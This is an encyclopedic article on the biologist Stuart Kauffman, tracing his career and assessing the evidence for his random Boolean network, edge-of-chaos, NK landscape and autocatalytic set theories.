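# Stuart Kauffman: from medicine to complexity theory and the limits of artificial intelligence

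## Training, posts and honours

Stuart Alan Kauffman (born 1939 in Sacramento, California) is an American physician and theoretical biologist. He is best known for his claim that much of the order in living things arises by itself and that natural selection then works on it. He helped to build the study of complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico, and he has also written on the origin of life, economics and the philosophy of mind. In recent years he and the computer scientist Andrea Roli have argued that no algorithm can have general intelligence. Kauffman has no degree in computer science, and the argument's premises come from his views in biology about what organisms do and how evolution produces new things. Weighing the argument therefore requires knowing where those premises came from and how they fared in biology.

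### Philosophy, then medicine

Kauffman graduated summa cum laude from Dartmouth College with a major in philosophy and psychology, according to *The Scientist and the Poet*, written for the college's alumni by Conn and Endicott (1987). He then went to Oxford on a Marshall Scholarship, which pays for Americans to study in Britain, and earned a second bachelor's degree, in philosophy, psychology and physiology. The MacArthur Foundation's *Stuart Alan Kauffman* (1987) dates the two degrees to 1960 and 1963, although Dartmouth counts him in the class of 1961.

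His teachers at Oxford included the philosopher Geoffrey Warnock and the psychologist Stuart Sutherland. In *Man who turned the lights on*, Hodges (1995) gives an example of the questions they set: how could a circuit of nerve cells let the eye detect an offset between two parallel lines that is smaller than the width of a single light-sensitive cell? Students had to invent a mechanism on the spot, and Kauffman later credited Oxford with training him to do this.

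Kauffman chose medicine over a career in philosophy. He spent a pre-medical year at the University of California, Berkeley, where a course in embryology introduced him to the problem of cell differentiation, or how the descendants of one fertilized egg become liver, nerve and skin cells. He received his M.D. from the University of California, San Francisco, in 1968, won the research prize in his class, and interned at Cincinnati General Hospital.

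### How the question arose

In 1961 and 1963, the French biologists François Jacob and Jacques Monod reported that genes in the bacterium *E. coli* turn one another on and off, which gave embryologists a new discovery to work with. Kauffman begins the history of his field with that result in *The Sciences of Complexity and Origins of Order*.

A gene is a stretch of DNA from which the cell makes a protein. Some proteins attach to the DNA beside another gene and switch that gene on or off, which biologists call gene regulation. A liver cell and a kidney cell differ largely because different genes are active in them. Kauffman (2006), in *Systems Biology*, estimated that humans have about 30,000 genes, controlled by perhaps 2,500 regulatory proteins.

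Switches that control other switches form a circuit, and a circuit can settle into more than one steady pattern of activity, which offered a possible explanation of cell types. But Kauffman assumed that a cell had about 100,000 genes, a common estimate until around 2000, which raised the question of how so large a circuit could behave in an orderly way. Natural selection might have built it connection by connection. Or order might appear even if the connections were made more or less at random, in which case, as Kauffman told Hodges, selection "wouldn't have to work quite so hard".

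The second possibility is a case of self-organization, in which order arises from the interactions of a system's parts, without a designer or selection. In physics, for example, oil in water forms a sphere, and water vapour freezes into six-sided snowflakes. Kauffman wanted to know whether anything comparable happens in a network of genes.

In *Order for Free*, Kauffman (1996) argues that selection works by accumulating small improvements. If a cell's dynamics were chaotic, small changes would send its behaviour off in unrelated directions, and selection would have nothing reliable to build on. He therefore doubts that selection could have begun without some earlier order. He does not reject Darwin, and in the same essay he calls selection "a major force in evolution". He asks for a theory of how it acts on systems that already organize themselves, which he found in neither physics nor biology.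 His reasoning shows at most that some order had to come before selection. How much of the order in a modern cell has that origin is an empirical question. He had no data on it when he started, and has said that he held the idea "on no good grounds whatsoever".

Accounts differ on how Kauffman's work on genetic circuits began. Hodges writes that he invented them in little notebooks at Berkeley in about 1964. In a 2010 interview with the University of Vermont, Kauffman said he had worked on complexity since he was 24, which fits that date. Kevin Kelly, in the chapter *The Butterfly Sleeps* of *Out of Control*, instead describes him as a medical student at Dartmouth, standing before a bookshop window and imagining a book of his own, its pages covered with a tangle of arrows. Kauffman's Dartmouth degree was in philosophy and psychology, so Kelly has at least part of the setting wrong. Kauffman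 took the notebooks to San Francisco, where he filled them with model genomes when he was supposed to be learning anatomy. There he also simulated his first random networks on a computer and was delighted to find order in them.

### From Chicago to Pennsylvania

The University of Chicago appointed Kauffman assistant professor of theoretical biology in 1969. He began work there on the chemical origin of life but turned to the fruit fly *Drosophila*, which he studied for ten to twelve years. The fly is a standard laboratory animal for studying how an egg becomes a body, so he could study differentiation in real embryos while also modelling it theoretically. In 1971 he also proposed that cancer cells may be unused cell types, states that the gene network can produce but that do not occur in normal development. In the same period he attended the meetings on theoretical biology that the embryologist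 Conrad Waddington organized. According to Hordijk (2019), in *StuFest*, many of the participants favoured a more "structuralist" biology, which looks for the causes of living form in the organization of organisms as well as in selection.

Kauffman next went to the National Cancer Institute, where he met his military obligation during the Vietnam War as a Public Health Service officer. Published dates for the move conflict: Conn and Endicott put it in 1969, while the MacArthur Foundation lists him at Chicago until 1975. The reference entry *Kauffman, Stuart Alan* gives the most detailed chronology, with Kauffman at Chicago from 1969 to 1973 and then a research associate in the institute's Laboratory of Theoretical Biology for two years. The foundation's biography does not mention the institute, which may be why it extends his time at Chicago to 1975.

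In 1975 he moved to the medical school of the University of Pennsylvania, where he became professor of biochemistry and biophysics. Much of his research there concerned the cell cycle, the repeated round of growth and division, which he tried to explain as a chemical oscillation. He also studied how the first patterns form in a developing egg. The year he left is uncertain. The MacArthur Foundation and Bennington College give 1995, while other biographies give 1994. Hodges counts 19 years at Pennsylvania, which also implies 1994. The website of the university's Perelman School of Medicine lists him as emeritus without dates.

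His most practical idea also dates from his time in Pennsylvania. In the early 1980s he heard a lecture in Boston on evolving new genes in bacteria, and realized that bacteria given random DNA could make billions of random proteins. An experimenter could then count how many did something useful, such as speeding up a chosen chemical reaction. This would let a laboratory answer his old question of how much function chance supplies before selection begins.

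With Marc Ballivet of the University of Geneva, he turned the idea into a patent application, first filed in Switzerland on 30 March 1985. The method is to make large numbers of partly or wholly random DNA sequences, put them into cells that produce the corresponding proteins, screen the proteins for a chosen property, and isolate the DNA behind any that pass so that it can be used to manufacture more. BioCentury's *Ixsys deal* (1995) reported that the San Diego company Ixsys took an exclusive worldwide licence in March 1995. By then, according to BioWorld, the inventors had patents in Britain, France, Switzerland and some Asian countries, and were still waiting for one in the United States. Canada granted them a patent 23 years after they applied (Ballivet and Kauffman, 2009).

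In *Order for Free*, Kauffman hoped the method would produce vaccines against almost any disease within five years. That did not happen, although drug researchers now routinely search large libraries of random molecules.

### The Santa Fe Institute

The institute most people associate with Kauffman began with George Cowan, a chemist at Los Alamos National Laboratory who worried that scientists and humanists had split into camps that ignored one another. German's *Conception to birth* traces its history from weekly discussions at Los Alamos in 1982 to incorporation in May 1984 and two founding workshops that autumn. The founders wanted to apply the tools of physics, computation and biology to problems that cut across many fields, including human behaviour. They wanted no departments, partly because a physicist and a biologist who hoped to work together had to ask one department or the other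 for money. They imagined a graduate university with an endowment of about $250 million, but their whole budget for 1986 was $97,000, and the institute became a place for workshops and visiting researchers.

The University of Vermont called Kauffman a co-founder of the institute in a 2009 announcement, but German's history does not support this. German names him among the scientists whom the institute attracted through its summer 1986 events, mainly a two-week workshop on complex adaptive systems.

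As the term is used at Santa Fe, a complex system has many parts that interact in many different ways, so that the whole behaves in ways nobody would expect from the individual parts. Cells and economies are examples. Kauffman holds that the field could not develop before the computer, because the differential equations of earlier physics could not handle so many unlike variables at once. He calls the computer a "macroscope", an instrument for seeing how a whole behaves. The definition of a complex system is loose, and when the University of Vermont's interviewer asked what unifies the field theoretically, he acknowledged that the question had no adequate answer yet.

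Kauffman was still teaching in Philadelphia when he began to spend half his time in Santa Fe. In 1987 the MacArthur Foundation named him one of 32 new fellows and gave him $290,000 over five years, with no conditions. The institute's early budgets could hardly have covered a senior professor's salary, and Hodges reports that the fellowship enabled him to stay. He remained a resident professor until 1997 and wrote his 1993 and 1995 books during those years.

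Others came to think the institute had promised too much, and Kauffman partly agreed. In 2010 he compared its early years to the British railway boom, in which the initial enthusiasm was followed by a crash, and builders laid most of the track after the crash.

### A company and four more institutions

Kauffman's 1995 book, *At Home in the Universe*, attracted business readers, and the accounting firm Ernst & Young bought 1,500 copies for its staff. A year later Kauffman and the firm started Bios Group, a company in Santa Fe that applied models of complex systems to business problems. He was its chief scientific officer and chaired its board. Its clients included Ford, Boeing, Texas Instruments and the US tax authority. NuTech Solutions acquired the company in 2003.

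He went back to gene regulation at the University of Calgary in 2005. The Alberta research agency iCORE gave him a chair and $4.6 million over five years towards a new Institute for Biocomplexity and Informatics, which he directed. iCORE's *Dr. Stuart Kauffman* describes its aim as working out the networks by which genes control one another, with cancer cells as the main application. This revived his 1971 proposal that if a cancer cell is a cell type the body normally leaves unused, a drug might push it into a harmless type instead of killing it. He had already told Howard, in *Interview with Stuart Kauffman*, that vitamin A has this effect on certain cancer cells.

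From 2009 to 2012 he also held a Finland Distinguished Professorship at Tampere University of Technology, for a project on models of gene networks that include random fluctuation. In 2010 he joined the University of Vermont, with a joint appointment in medicine and engineering. The university announced a three-year residency, though he seems to have stayed about two years.

In the interview he gave on arriving there, Kauffman expressed an early version of his view of machines and minds. He asked how one could model people who look for ways around a new financial regulation, and doubted that an algorithm could capture them. He said, without offering a proof, "I don't think the human mind is algorithmic."

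Kauffman joined the Institute for Systems Biology in Seattle in 2013. The institute's *People* page now lists him as affiliate faculty and as an emeritus professor of the University of Pennsylvania. He is also on the external faculty of the Konrad Lorenz Institute in Austria, according to that institute's *Stuart Kauffman* page.

| Years | Institution | Post |
|---|---|---|
| 1969–1973 | University of Chicago | Assistant professor |
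| 1973–1975 | National Cancer Institute | Research associate |
| 1975–1994 or 1995 | University of Pennsylvania | Associate professor, later professor; now emeritus |
| 1986–1997 | Santa Fe Institute | Resident professor |
| 1996–2003 | Bios Group | Founder and chief scientific officer |
| 2005–2009 | University of Calgary | Professor and institute director |
| 2009–2012 | Tampere University of Technology | Finland Distinguished Professor |
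| 2010–about 2012 | University of Vermont | Professor |
| 2013–present | Institute for Systems Biology | Now affiliate faculty |

### Honours

Kauffman's first major scientific award was the Wiener Medal, which the American Society for Cybernetics gives for work on control and communication in machines and living things. Some biographies date it to 1969 and others to 1973. The society's *ASC Awards* lists him under 1969 and has no recipient for 1973, so the earlier year is very probably right. A small doubt remains because the list combines the Wiener Medal with the McCulloch Award and does not mark which one each person received.

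The Accademia dei Lincei, Italy's national academy of sciences, gave Kauffman a gold medal in 1990, and the Royal Society of Canada elected him a fellow in 2009, while he was at Calgary. He received the Herbert Simon Award for complex systems in 2013 and the Prigogine Medal in 2018. The Wessex Institute describes the Prigogine Medal as an annual award to a leading scientist in ecological systems.

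## Random Boolean networks and order without selection

Kauffman built gene circuits at random to find out how much order chance alone could supply. He described the method in a 1967 report with Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist who had modelled nerve cells as on/off switches in the 1940s, and at greater length in a 1969 paper. *Ensembles, Dynamics, and Cell Types* (Bornholdt and Kauffman, 2019), a look back at the 1969 paper, credits Sugita with treating genes as logical switches earlier, from 1961. In the 1960s nobody knew the wiring of a real cell, and Kauffman's new step was to ask how circuits of a given kind behave on average, whatever their exact wiring.

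### The model and its attractors

A random Boolean network consists of N elements, which here stand for genes, and each gene is either on or off. The modeller picks K genes at random as the inputs of each gene, then gives each gene a random rule. The rule is a table that gives the gene's next state for every combination of inputs. Two inputs have four combinations, so there are sixteen possible rules, including "and" and "or". All the genes update at the same time. Only the construction of the network is random, so each state of the finished network has exactly one successor.

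A network of N genes has 2^N states. Because that number is finite, the network eventually returns to a state it has already visited. Each state has only one successor, so the network then repeats the same sequence forever. The repeating state or cycle of states is called an attractor, and the states that lead to it form its basin.

Kauffman proposed that cell types are attractors. In 1963, Jacob and Monod had described a pair of genes that switch each other off and so have two steady states. Kauffman extended this idea to the whole genome. On his account, a liver cell is one attractor of the human gene network and a nerve cell is another, and a cell differentiates when a signal or a random fluctuation pushes it from one basin of attraction into another.

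A network of three genes, A, B and C, can show how this works. A is on at the next step if B and C are both on now, B if A or C is on, and C if A or B is on. The table gives the states in the order A, B, C, with 1 for on and 0 for off.

| State now | Next state | Attractor it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 000 | 000 |
| 001 | 010 | Cycle 001/010 |
| 010 | 001 | Cycle 001/010 |
| 011 | 111 | 111 |
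| 100 | 011 | 111 |
| 101 | 011 | 111 |
| 110 | 011 | 111 |
| 111 | 111 | 111 |

The network has three attractors: 000, with a basin of one state; the cycle, with a basin of two; and 111, with a basin of five. They differ in how stable they are when a single gene switches on or off. If any one gene in 111 switches off, the network returns to 111. If one gene in 000 switches on, the network never returns to 000. It goes to 111 if the gene was A, and into the cycle if it was B or C. In Kauffman's terms, 111 is a stable cell type, and 000 is a cell type that can turn into either of the others.

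Bornholdt and Kauffman report that large networks with two inputs per gene return to the same attractor after about 90 per cent of accidental changes to a single gene's state, and move to one of only a few others after the rest. Real cell types likewise turn directly into only a few others, and reach the rest through intermediate types.

### Order, chaos and the boundary between them

Whether a large network behaves in this orderly way depends on how far a disturbance spreads. N genes with K inputs each have NK connections between them, so each gene feeds K genes on average. When one gene flips, every gene that it feeds moves to a different row of its table. Let p be the chance that a row gives "on". The old row and the new one differ if the first gives "on" and the second "off", or the reverse, which has a probability of p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p. One flipped gene therefore changes, on average,

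2p(1 − p)K

genes at the next step.

With p = 0.5 the expression equals K/2. At K = 1 each flip changes half a gene on average, and the disturbance dies out. At K = 3 it changes one and a half, which compounds to more than fifty genes after ten steps. At K = 2 it changes exactly one, which puts the disturbance at the boundary between dying out and spreading. Physicists call this boundary criticality. Networks with more inputs can also be critical if their rules give one answer much more often than the other. At K = 4, p must be about 0.85 or 0.15. *Canalization as a stabilizing principle of gene regulatory networks* (Kadelka, 2026) credits this account of the boundary to the physicists Derrida and Pomeau, who published it in 1986. Kauffman had found the orderly behaviour of K = 2 networks by simulation 17 years earlier.

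A chaotic network could not work as a cell because its cycles are too long. In the extreme case, where each of N genes takes inputs from all the others, a typical cycle has 2^(N/2) states. A network of only 200 genes would need 2^100 steps to complete one cycle, which at a microsecond per step is about 40 quadrillion years. In a deeply ordered network, by contrast, most genes stay fixed and signals do not spread. Kauffman came to believe that living cells are at or near the boundary between order and chaos, known as the "edge of chaos".

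The phrase "edge of chaos" came from Norman Packard, who in 1988 reported evidence that computation also flourishes at this boundary between order and chaos. He worked with cellular automata, which are rows of identical cells that all follow one rule. In *Dynamics, Computation, and the "Edge of Chaos"*, Mitchell, Crutchfield and Hraber ran a similar experiment in 1993, got very different results and concluded that Packard had misinterpreted his. Their finding does not directly concern Kauffman's networks, but it removed one reason to expect evolution to favour the boundary.

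The hypothesis also has an internal difficulty. Order arises without selection in any random network with few enough inputs, but criticality requires K and p to fall on a thin line, which almost all networks miss. Bornholdt and Kauffman accept this and reintroduce selection. They cite a simulation by Torres-Sosa and colleagues (2012), who mutated ordered and chaotic networks one connection or table entry at a time and kept the mutants that gained a new attractor. Both populations evolved to criticality. In this version of the hypothesis, selection keeps the cell at the boundary between order and chaos, and the other properties of critical networks follow without further selection.

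### The square-root law and its correction

In Kauffman's 1969 simulations of networks with K = 2, both the length of the cycles and the number of attractors seemed to grow as the square root of N. He could then compare the number of attractors with the number of cell types in an organism. A network of 100,000 genes, the figure he assumed for a human cell, would have about 316 attractors, and one of 20,000 genes, closer to today's count of human protein-coding genes, would have about 141. Humans have a few hundred cell types, according to the textbook *Complex and Adaptive Dynamical Systems* (2008). Kauffman also compared species, using the amount of DNA per cell as a stand-in for the number of genes, and found that the number of cell types rose roughly as predicted.

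Kauffman undercounted the attractors because he started each network from up to 200 random states and listed only the attractors it reached, which misses any with a tiny basin. In later simulations with more starting points, the number of attractors grew in proportion to N, and Kauffman and Joshua Socolar then reported even faster growth. Samuelsson and Troein (2003), in *The Number of Attractors in Kauffman Networks*, proved that the average number of attractors in these K = 2 networks grows faster than any power of N.

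They counted the cycles of each length separately. The average number of steady states is exactly one, whatever the size of the network. The number of cycles of two or three steps grows as the cube root of N, of four or five steps in proportion to N, and of seven steps as N cubed. The exponent keeps rising with the length of the cycle, so for any power of N, there is a cycle length whose numbers grow faster. They also showed that the error had come from sampling too few starting states. When they sampled only 100 per network, their simulations reproduced the square root very closely.

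In *Number of attractors in the critical Kauffman model is exponential*, Fink and Sheldon (2023) obtained an exact growth rate for a simpler case, in which each gene has one input and every gene that matters copies or inverts its input. The average number of attractors in these networks grows as 1.213^N. Fink and Sheldon expect exponential growth at K = 2 as well, though their proof does not cover it. The average is a poor guide to the typical network because rare networks with enormous numbers of attractors dominate it.

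Bornholdt and Kauffman admit that the 2003 proof disproved one of the two central predictions of 1969, and they quote the physicist Barbara Drossel's verdict that Kauffman's biological data and simulation data were "both incorrect". They argue that the extra attractors exist only because all the genes change at exactly the same time, which never happens in a cell. In the three-gene example, if B and C in the state 001 change one at a time, the network goes to 011 or 000, depending on which changes first, and the cycle disappears. Two studies from 2005, one with genes that update at different times and the other with random noise, again found that the number of attractors grows roughly as the square root of the number of genes.

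This restores the theoretical claim for a more realistic model, but the claim still matches biology only loosely. Bornholdt and Kauffman reason that only regulatory genes should count, and that these increase faster than the genome as a whole. They therefore predict that the number of cell types grows as the amount of DNA to the power 0.63, but the data they cite give 0.88. For a tenfold increase in DNA, they predict about four times as many cell types, while the data give nearly eight times as many. They also say that the theory gives the right number for humans, about 285, but they get it by taking the square root of 81,000 "functional genes" of every kind. With the 2,500 or so regulatory proteins that Kauffman estimated in 2006, the same formula gives 50.

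### Tests on real cells

The proposal that cell types are attractors has held up better than the formula for the number of cell types. Huang, Eichler and colleagues (2005), in *Cell fates as high-dimensional attractor states of a complex gene regulatory network*, used two different chemical treatments to turn immature blood cells into neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, and tracked the activity of 2,773 genes. Gene activity in the two groups of cells first diverged and then converged on the same pattern, as expected if a neutrophil is an attractor. Two paths are limited evidence, but Kauffman and others later screened 1,500 approved drugs on a line of breast cancer cells and found 16 that made the cells mature and stop dividing. Those 16 paths also diverged and then converged. The result also supports his old idea about treating cancer, at least in cultured cells.

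Tests of criticality began with yeast. Two groups examined 154 strains, each with one gene deleted, and counted how many other genes changed their activity. Critical networks should show many small avalanches of change and a few large ones, in a fixed proportion, and the yeast data fitted this pattern. A larger study of 1,200 deletions found that each changed gene altered 0.89 others on average, which put the network slightly on the ordered side of criticality.

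Nykter and colleagues (2008) tested macrophages, immune cells that engulf microbes. They exposed the cells to several substances that trigger their microbe detectors and measured gene activity across the genome over time. Then they asked whether similar patterns of activity grew more alike, as in an ordered network, or less alike, as in a chaotic one. They measured similarity with a method from algorithmic information theory, which they had first checked on artificial networks of known type. The patterns stayed about as similar as they had been, as in a critical network. Kauffman co-authored this paper and the 1,200-strain yeast study.

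Kauffman also co-authored the broadest survey. In *Logic and connectivity jointly determine criticality in biological gene regulatory networks* (2018), Daniels, Kim and colleagues examined 66 published Boolean models of particular biological circuits, from cell division to cell death, with between 5 and 321 elements. They calculated each model's average sensitivity, which is the average number of elements that change one step after a single element is flipped. The values clustered around 1. The final version, *Criticality distinguishes the ensemble of biological regulatory networks* (2018), covered 67 models and found all of them near-critical.

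The survey also shows that real circuits get their order differently from Kauffman's first model. Daniels and colleagues built random networks with the same average number of inputs and the same average bias as each real circuit, and most were much more chaotic. The real circuits are more orderly because most of their rules are canalizing, which means that one input, at one of its values, determines the outcome regardless of the others. An "and" rule is canalizing because a single "off" input switches the gene off. Kauffman himself proposed such rules for genes soon after 1969.

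How much this supports Kauffman's argument depends on why cells have canalizing rules. Kadelka lists three possible reasons: selection for robustness, selection for the capacity to evolve, and the chemistry of gene regulation, which may produce such rules by default. Only the third would be order without selection. If it is correct, a modified version of Kauffman's idea still holds, because random networks in which every input is canalizing in turn have an average sensitivity of exactly 1, however many inputs each gene has.

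*Effective connectivity determines the critical dynamics of biochemical networks* (2021) called the criticality of such networks "widely accepted". But *Models of Cell Processes are Far from the Edge of Chaos* (2023), by Park, Costa and colleagues, reached the opposite conclusion from 72 models in the database that Daniels and colleagues had used. The disagreement comes mainly from how they measured. Average sensitivity tracks a disturbance for only one step from a random state, whereas Park and colleagues wrote software fast enough to run thousands of copies of each network until they settled. They found that most disturbances from within the network died away, and that even the large ones that lasted often had little effect on what the cell would do.

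They also found that elements representing outside signals had distorted the earlier measurements. These elements keep whatever value they are given, so a flipped one never returns to its original value. Kadelka agrees that correcting for this moves most models into the ordered regime. He adds that researchers may prefer to publish models that look critical, or may build canalizing rules into them from the start. Park and colleagues note that Kauffman could still be right, because each model covers a single module of a cell, and ordered modules might become critical when they work together.

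*Patterns of extreme outlier gene expression suggest an edge of chaos effect* (September 2025) suggests that bursts of extreme gene activity in a few individuals might be small disturbances that the wider network contains, though this is still a conjecture. *Correcting hidden sampling biases in null models of canalizing Boolean networks* (2026) re-examines 122 published models using corrected versions of the random networks that researchers use for comparison. On present evidence, cells are clearly not chaotic, and the models place them on the ordered side of the boundary between order and chaos more often than on the boundary itself. This supports Kauffman's original claim that cells are ordered better than his later, more famous claim that they lie at the edge of chaos.

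### Fitness landscapes and two books

In the 1980s Kauffman developed a second model, the NK landscape, to ask how well selection can improve a system whose parts affect one another. N is the number of genes in an organism, each with two versions, and K is the number of other genes that influence how much each gene contributes to fitness, with the contributions drawn at random. If K = 0, each gene can improve independently, and the landscape has a single peak that selection can reach one mutation at a time. If every gene affects every other, one mutation redraws all the contributions, so a genotype's fitness is unrelated to that of its neighbours, the N genotypes one mutation away. Each genotype then has a one in N + 1 chance of being fitter than all its neighbours, so there are on average 2^N/(N + 1) peaks, or about 93 for ten genes. Selection soon gets stuck on one of them, usually a mediocre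 one. The model makes precise Kauffman's argument that selection needs a system in which small changes have small effects.

*The Origins of Order* (1993) combined the networks and the landscapes with his theory that life began from sets of molecules that help to make one another. It argued that self-organization may account for as much of the order in organisms as selection does, and that the typical properties of self-organizing systems persist despite selection where it is too weak to remove them. The book also argued that selection tends to bring such systems to the edge of chaos.

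*At Home in the Universe* (1995) presented the case to general readers and extended it. In a passage that Hodges quotes, Kauffman wrote that "laws of complexity spontaneously generate much of the order of the natural world." He applied the same ideas to the economy, which he described as a web of technologies, and compared the climb up a fitness landscape to a learning curve, on which improvements come quickly at first and then more and more slowly. He also hoped that a science of complexity would restore a sense of the sacred that earlier science had removed. The evidence for the networks was uncertain and did not support these broader claims.

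### "Fact-free science"

The British evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith dismissed the Santa Fe researchers' computer simulations as "fact free science". The journalist John Horgan quoted the remark when he criticized the institute in a 1995 article and in his 1996 book *The End of Science*, where he accused Kauffman and his colleagues of having more style than substance.

Kauffman answered years later in Horgan's Scientific American interview, *Scientific Seeker Stuart Kauffman on Free Will, God, ESP and Other Mysteries*. He said the work seemed free of facts because it was looking for "formal cause laws", which follow from the mathematics of a system's organization and not from the particular causes at work in it. The formula 2p(1 − p)K is an example, since it holds for genes, light bulbs or anything else wired up in the same way. This reply supports the mathematical claim that K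 = 2 networks are critical, but Kauffman had also claimed that cells are critical, which needs data. He seems to have known this, because in the same answer he described the data on cells as "weak".

The philosopher Roger Sansom made a more specific objection in *Ingenious Genes* (2011). Kauffman's networks run through fixed patterns of activity, but Sansom argued that a developing cell has to adjust its genes to varying conditions, and that evolution has shaped gene networks to do this. His explanation relies on how several regulatory proteins combine their effects on one gene, which Kauffman had assigned at random in 1969. The later finding that real circuits differ from random ones mainly in their rules supports Sansom's argument.

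Horgan himself relented, writing in his introduction to the interview, "In retrospect, I was far too hard on Kauffman." He praised Kauffman for asking the right questions, even if he might not have the answers. A documentary film about Kauffman had changed his mind, and he cited no new results, though some existed. By 2026 biologists had published more than 150 Boolean models of particular gene circuits, by Kadelka's count, over 80 per cent of them since 2012. These models take their wiring and rules from experiments instead of drawing them at random, and some reproduce the sequence of gene activity in a dividing yeast cell. *A Dataset of Benchmark Boolean Models for Gene Regulatory Networks* ranks Boolean networks among the most popular tools for studying gene regulation. Models of Kauffman's type now include the facts that Maynard Smith found lacking, but those facts have not confirmed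 everything Kauffman concluded from his models.

Kauffman's whole research programme depended on computers, from the networks of "light bulbs" he simulated at medical school to the landscapes he studied at Santa Fe. Each model cell was a program whose rules and starting state completely determined its future. He wanted to find general laws with these programs. In 1995 he told Hodges he had a hunch that science would soon discover "all kinds of laws about collective emergent phenomena", but he later denied that any law governs the evolution of life.

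## Self-maintaining systems and possibilities that cannot be listed in advance

While Kauffman was working on random gene networks, he also asked whether chance could produce molecules that reproduce, which are more basic than an orderly cell. Most researchers expected molecular reproduction to depend on the double helix, in which each strand is a template for the other. Leslie Orgel of the Salk Institute and others tried for about 40 years, without success, to make RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, copy itself in this way without enzymes. Kauffman (2011), in *Approaches to the Origin of Life on Earth*, recalls that he wanted life to be possible even in a universe whose chemistry had no double helix. He published his alternative in 1971 and a fuller version in 1986.

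### Autocatalytic sets

A catalyst is a molecule that speeds up a reaction without being changed itself. In Kauffman's simplest case, molecule A catalyses the formation of B from smaller pieces, and B catalyses the formation of A. Neither molecule copies itself, but the pair reproduces for as long as the pieces last. An autocatalytic set extends this to any number of molecules. *Can a self-sustaining chemical network emerge due to just a few catalysts?* (2026) defines such a set exactly, with two conditions. Each reaction must have a catalyst from the food supply or from the set itself, and the set must be able to build all its ingredients from the food.

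The molecules in Kauffman's model are chains built from two kinds of unit, such as two amino acids, up to a maximum length. Chains can join end to end or split. A chain of ten units can split at nine places, so it can be made from two shorter chains in nine ways, and a chain of twenty can be made in nineteen. As the maximum length increases, the number of possible reactions therefore grows faster than the number of molecules. Kauffman did not know which molecules catalyse which reactions, so he gave every molecule the same small chance of catalysing any reaction. The table shows the result if that chance is one in a million.

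| Maximum length | Kinds of molecule | Joining reactions | Catalysts per reaction | Reactions catalysed per molecule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,046 | 16,388 | 0.002 | 0.016 |
| 16 | 131,070 | 1,835,012 | 0.13 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 2,097,150 | 37,748,740 | 2.1 | 38 |

Hardly any reaction has a catalyst at length 10, but most have one at length 20. The catalysts are also products of such reactions, so the mixture almost certainly contains an autocatalytic set. Kauffman took the idea of a threshold from the mathematicians Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi, who studied points with random lines between them. Once there are more than half as many lines as points, the small clusters begin to merge into one giant cluster. Kauffman (2013), in *Beyond Reductionism Twice*, compares this to water turning to ice, although the giant cluster grows continuously from nothing after the threshold.

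He also admits there that his first model was chemically implausible, because each molecule in it catalysed exponentially more reactions as the chains grew longer. The mathematician Mike Steel and the computer scientist Wim Hordijk later showed that a set appears when each molecule catalyses only one or two reactions on average, as in the middle row of the table.

In *The Implausibility of Metabolic Cycles on the Prebiotic Earth*, Orgel (2008) accepted Kauffman's mathematics, agreeing that a closed cycle can be written down on paper whatever the chance of catalysis. But he denied that such a cycle would take over a real solution, because the model ignores competing reactions. His example was a cycle of five peptides, short chains of ten amino acids each. Making them requires forming 45 particular bonds and avoiding others, so the catalysts must be selective as well as fast. Enzymes are selective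 because they fold into stable shapes, which chains of ten amino acids rarely do. Peptides rich in the amino acid histidine might join almost any two chains and so meet Kauffman's mathematical condition, but they would only produce a disordered mixture faster.

Kauffman has cited evidence that about 30 per cent of random peptides fold well. *Evolution before genes* gives their lengths as about 32 and 74 units, so the finding does not answer Orgel's objection about chains of ten. Longer chains may be selective enough, but they are harder to form without life. Orgel noted that amino acids in water do not form long chains in quantity without a source of energy. He thought other theories of life's origin faced the same difficulty.

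### Laboratory sets

Chemists have since built autocatalytic sets. Günter von Kiedrowski made two short DNA molecules, each of which joined the halves of the other, and Reza Ghadiri made a 32-unit peptide that joined its own two fragments. In *Design of a directed molecular network* (2004), Ashkenasy, Jagasia and colleagues compared 81 similar peptides, predicted which would help to form which, and tested nine. The nine formed a network with 25 catalytic links, in good agreement with the prediction.

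These experiments prove that molecules unlike DNA can reproduce together, but not that a set can arise unaided, because the chemists designed the peptides and supplied them in ready-made fragments. Orgel had already made this objection to Ghadiri's work. The finished peptides also act as templates that hold the fragments in place, whereas Kauffman's theory was meant to work without templates.

Niles Lehman's group left more to chance in *Spontaneous Network Formation Among Cooperative RNA Replicators* (Vaidya, Manapat and colleagues, 2012). They used fragments of a ribozyme, an RNA molecule that acts as a catalyst. They altered the short sequences by which the fragments recognize one another, so that some versions assembled only themselves and others assembled one another. According to *Hypercycle*, the selfish versions grew faster when the two kinds were separate, but the cooperative ones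 outgrew them when the two were mixed. The networks formed spontaneously, although, as Kauffman acknowledges, their fragments came from an RNA that had already evolved. In National Geographic's *A network of molecules, building each other at the dawn of life*, the biochemist Nick Lane objected that RNA takes a lot of energy to make, and that making it on the early Earth would have required minerals and other chemicals, which could have disrupted such networks.

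*Autocatalytic assembly of a chimeric aminoacyl-RNA synthetase ribozyme* (Radakovic, Todisco and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer experiment that also starts from ribozyme fragments. The assembled ribozyme attaches amino acids to RNA. Its loosely associated fragments slowly attach an amino acid to one of the fragments, which allows them to join into a much more active ribozyme. That ribozyme then speeds up the assembly of more copies. The cycle continued through repeated dilution. The researchers note that few experimental examples of such reactions exist.

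The broadest evidence comes from computer searches of metabolism. In *Is the emergence of life and of agency expected?*, Kauffman and Roli (2025) report that all 6,700 bacteria and archaea in one such search contain autocatalytic sets of small molecules. In an earlier study, the sets from ancient lineages of the two groups shared 175 molecules and 172 reactions, which themselves form an autocatalytic set. Kauffman and Roli suggest that the first life may have been such a set. But nobody has yet shown that any of these sets reproduces outside a cell, and billions of years of selection have shaped the metabolism in which they appear.

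The direct test of Kauffman's theory would be to increase the diversity of a random mixture until an autocatalytic set appears, but Kauffman and Roli say this experiment has still to be done. Even a positive result would not fully explain the origin of life. In *Required Levels of Catalysis for Emergence of Autocatalytic Sets*, Hordijk, Kauffman and Steel (2011) call such a network necessary for life's origin but not sufficient.

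### Agents, constraints and functions

An autocatalytic set can consist entirely of reactions that release energy, but cells also drive reactions that consume it. In *Investigations* (2000), Kauffman made this ability part of his definition of an autonomous agent, a system that reproduces itself and carries out at least one work cycle. A work cycle is a series of steps that does work and returns the machinery to its starting state.

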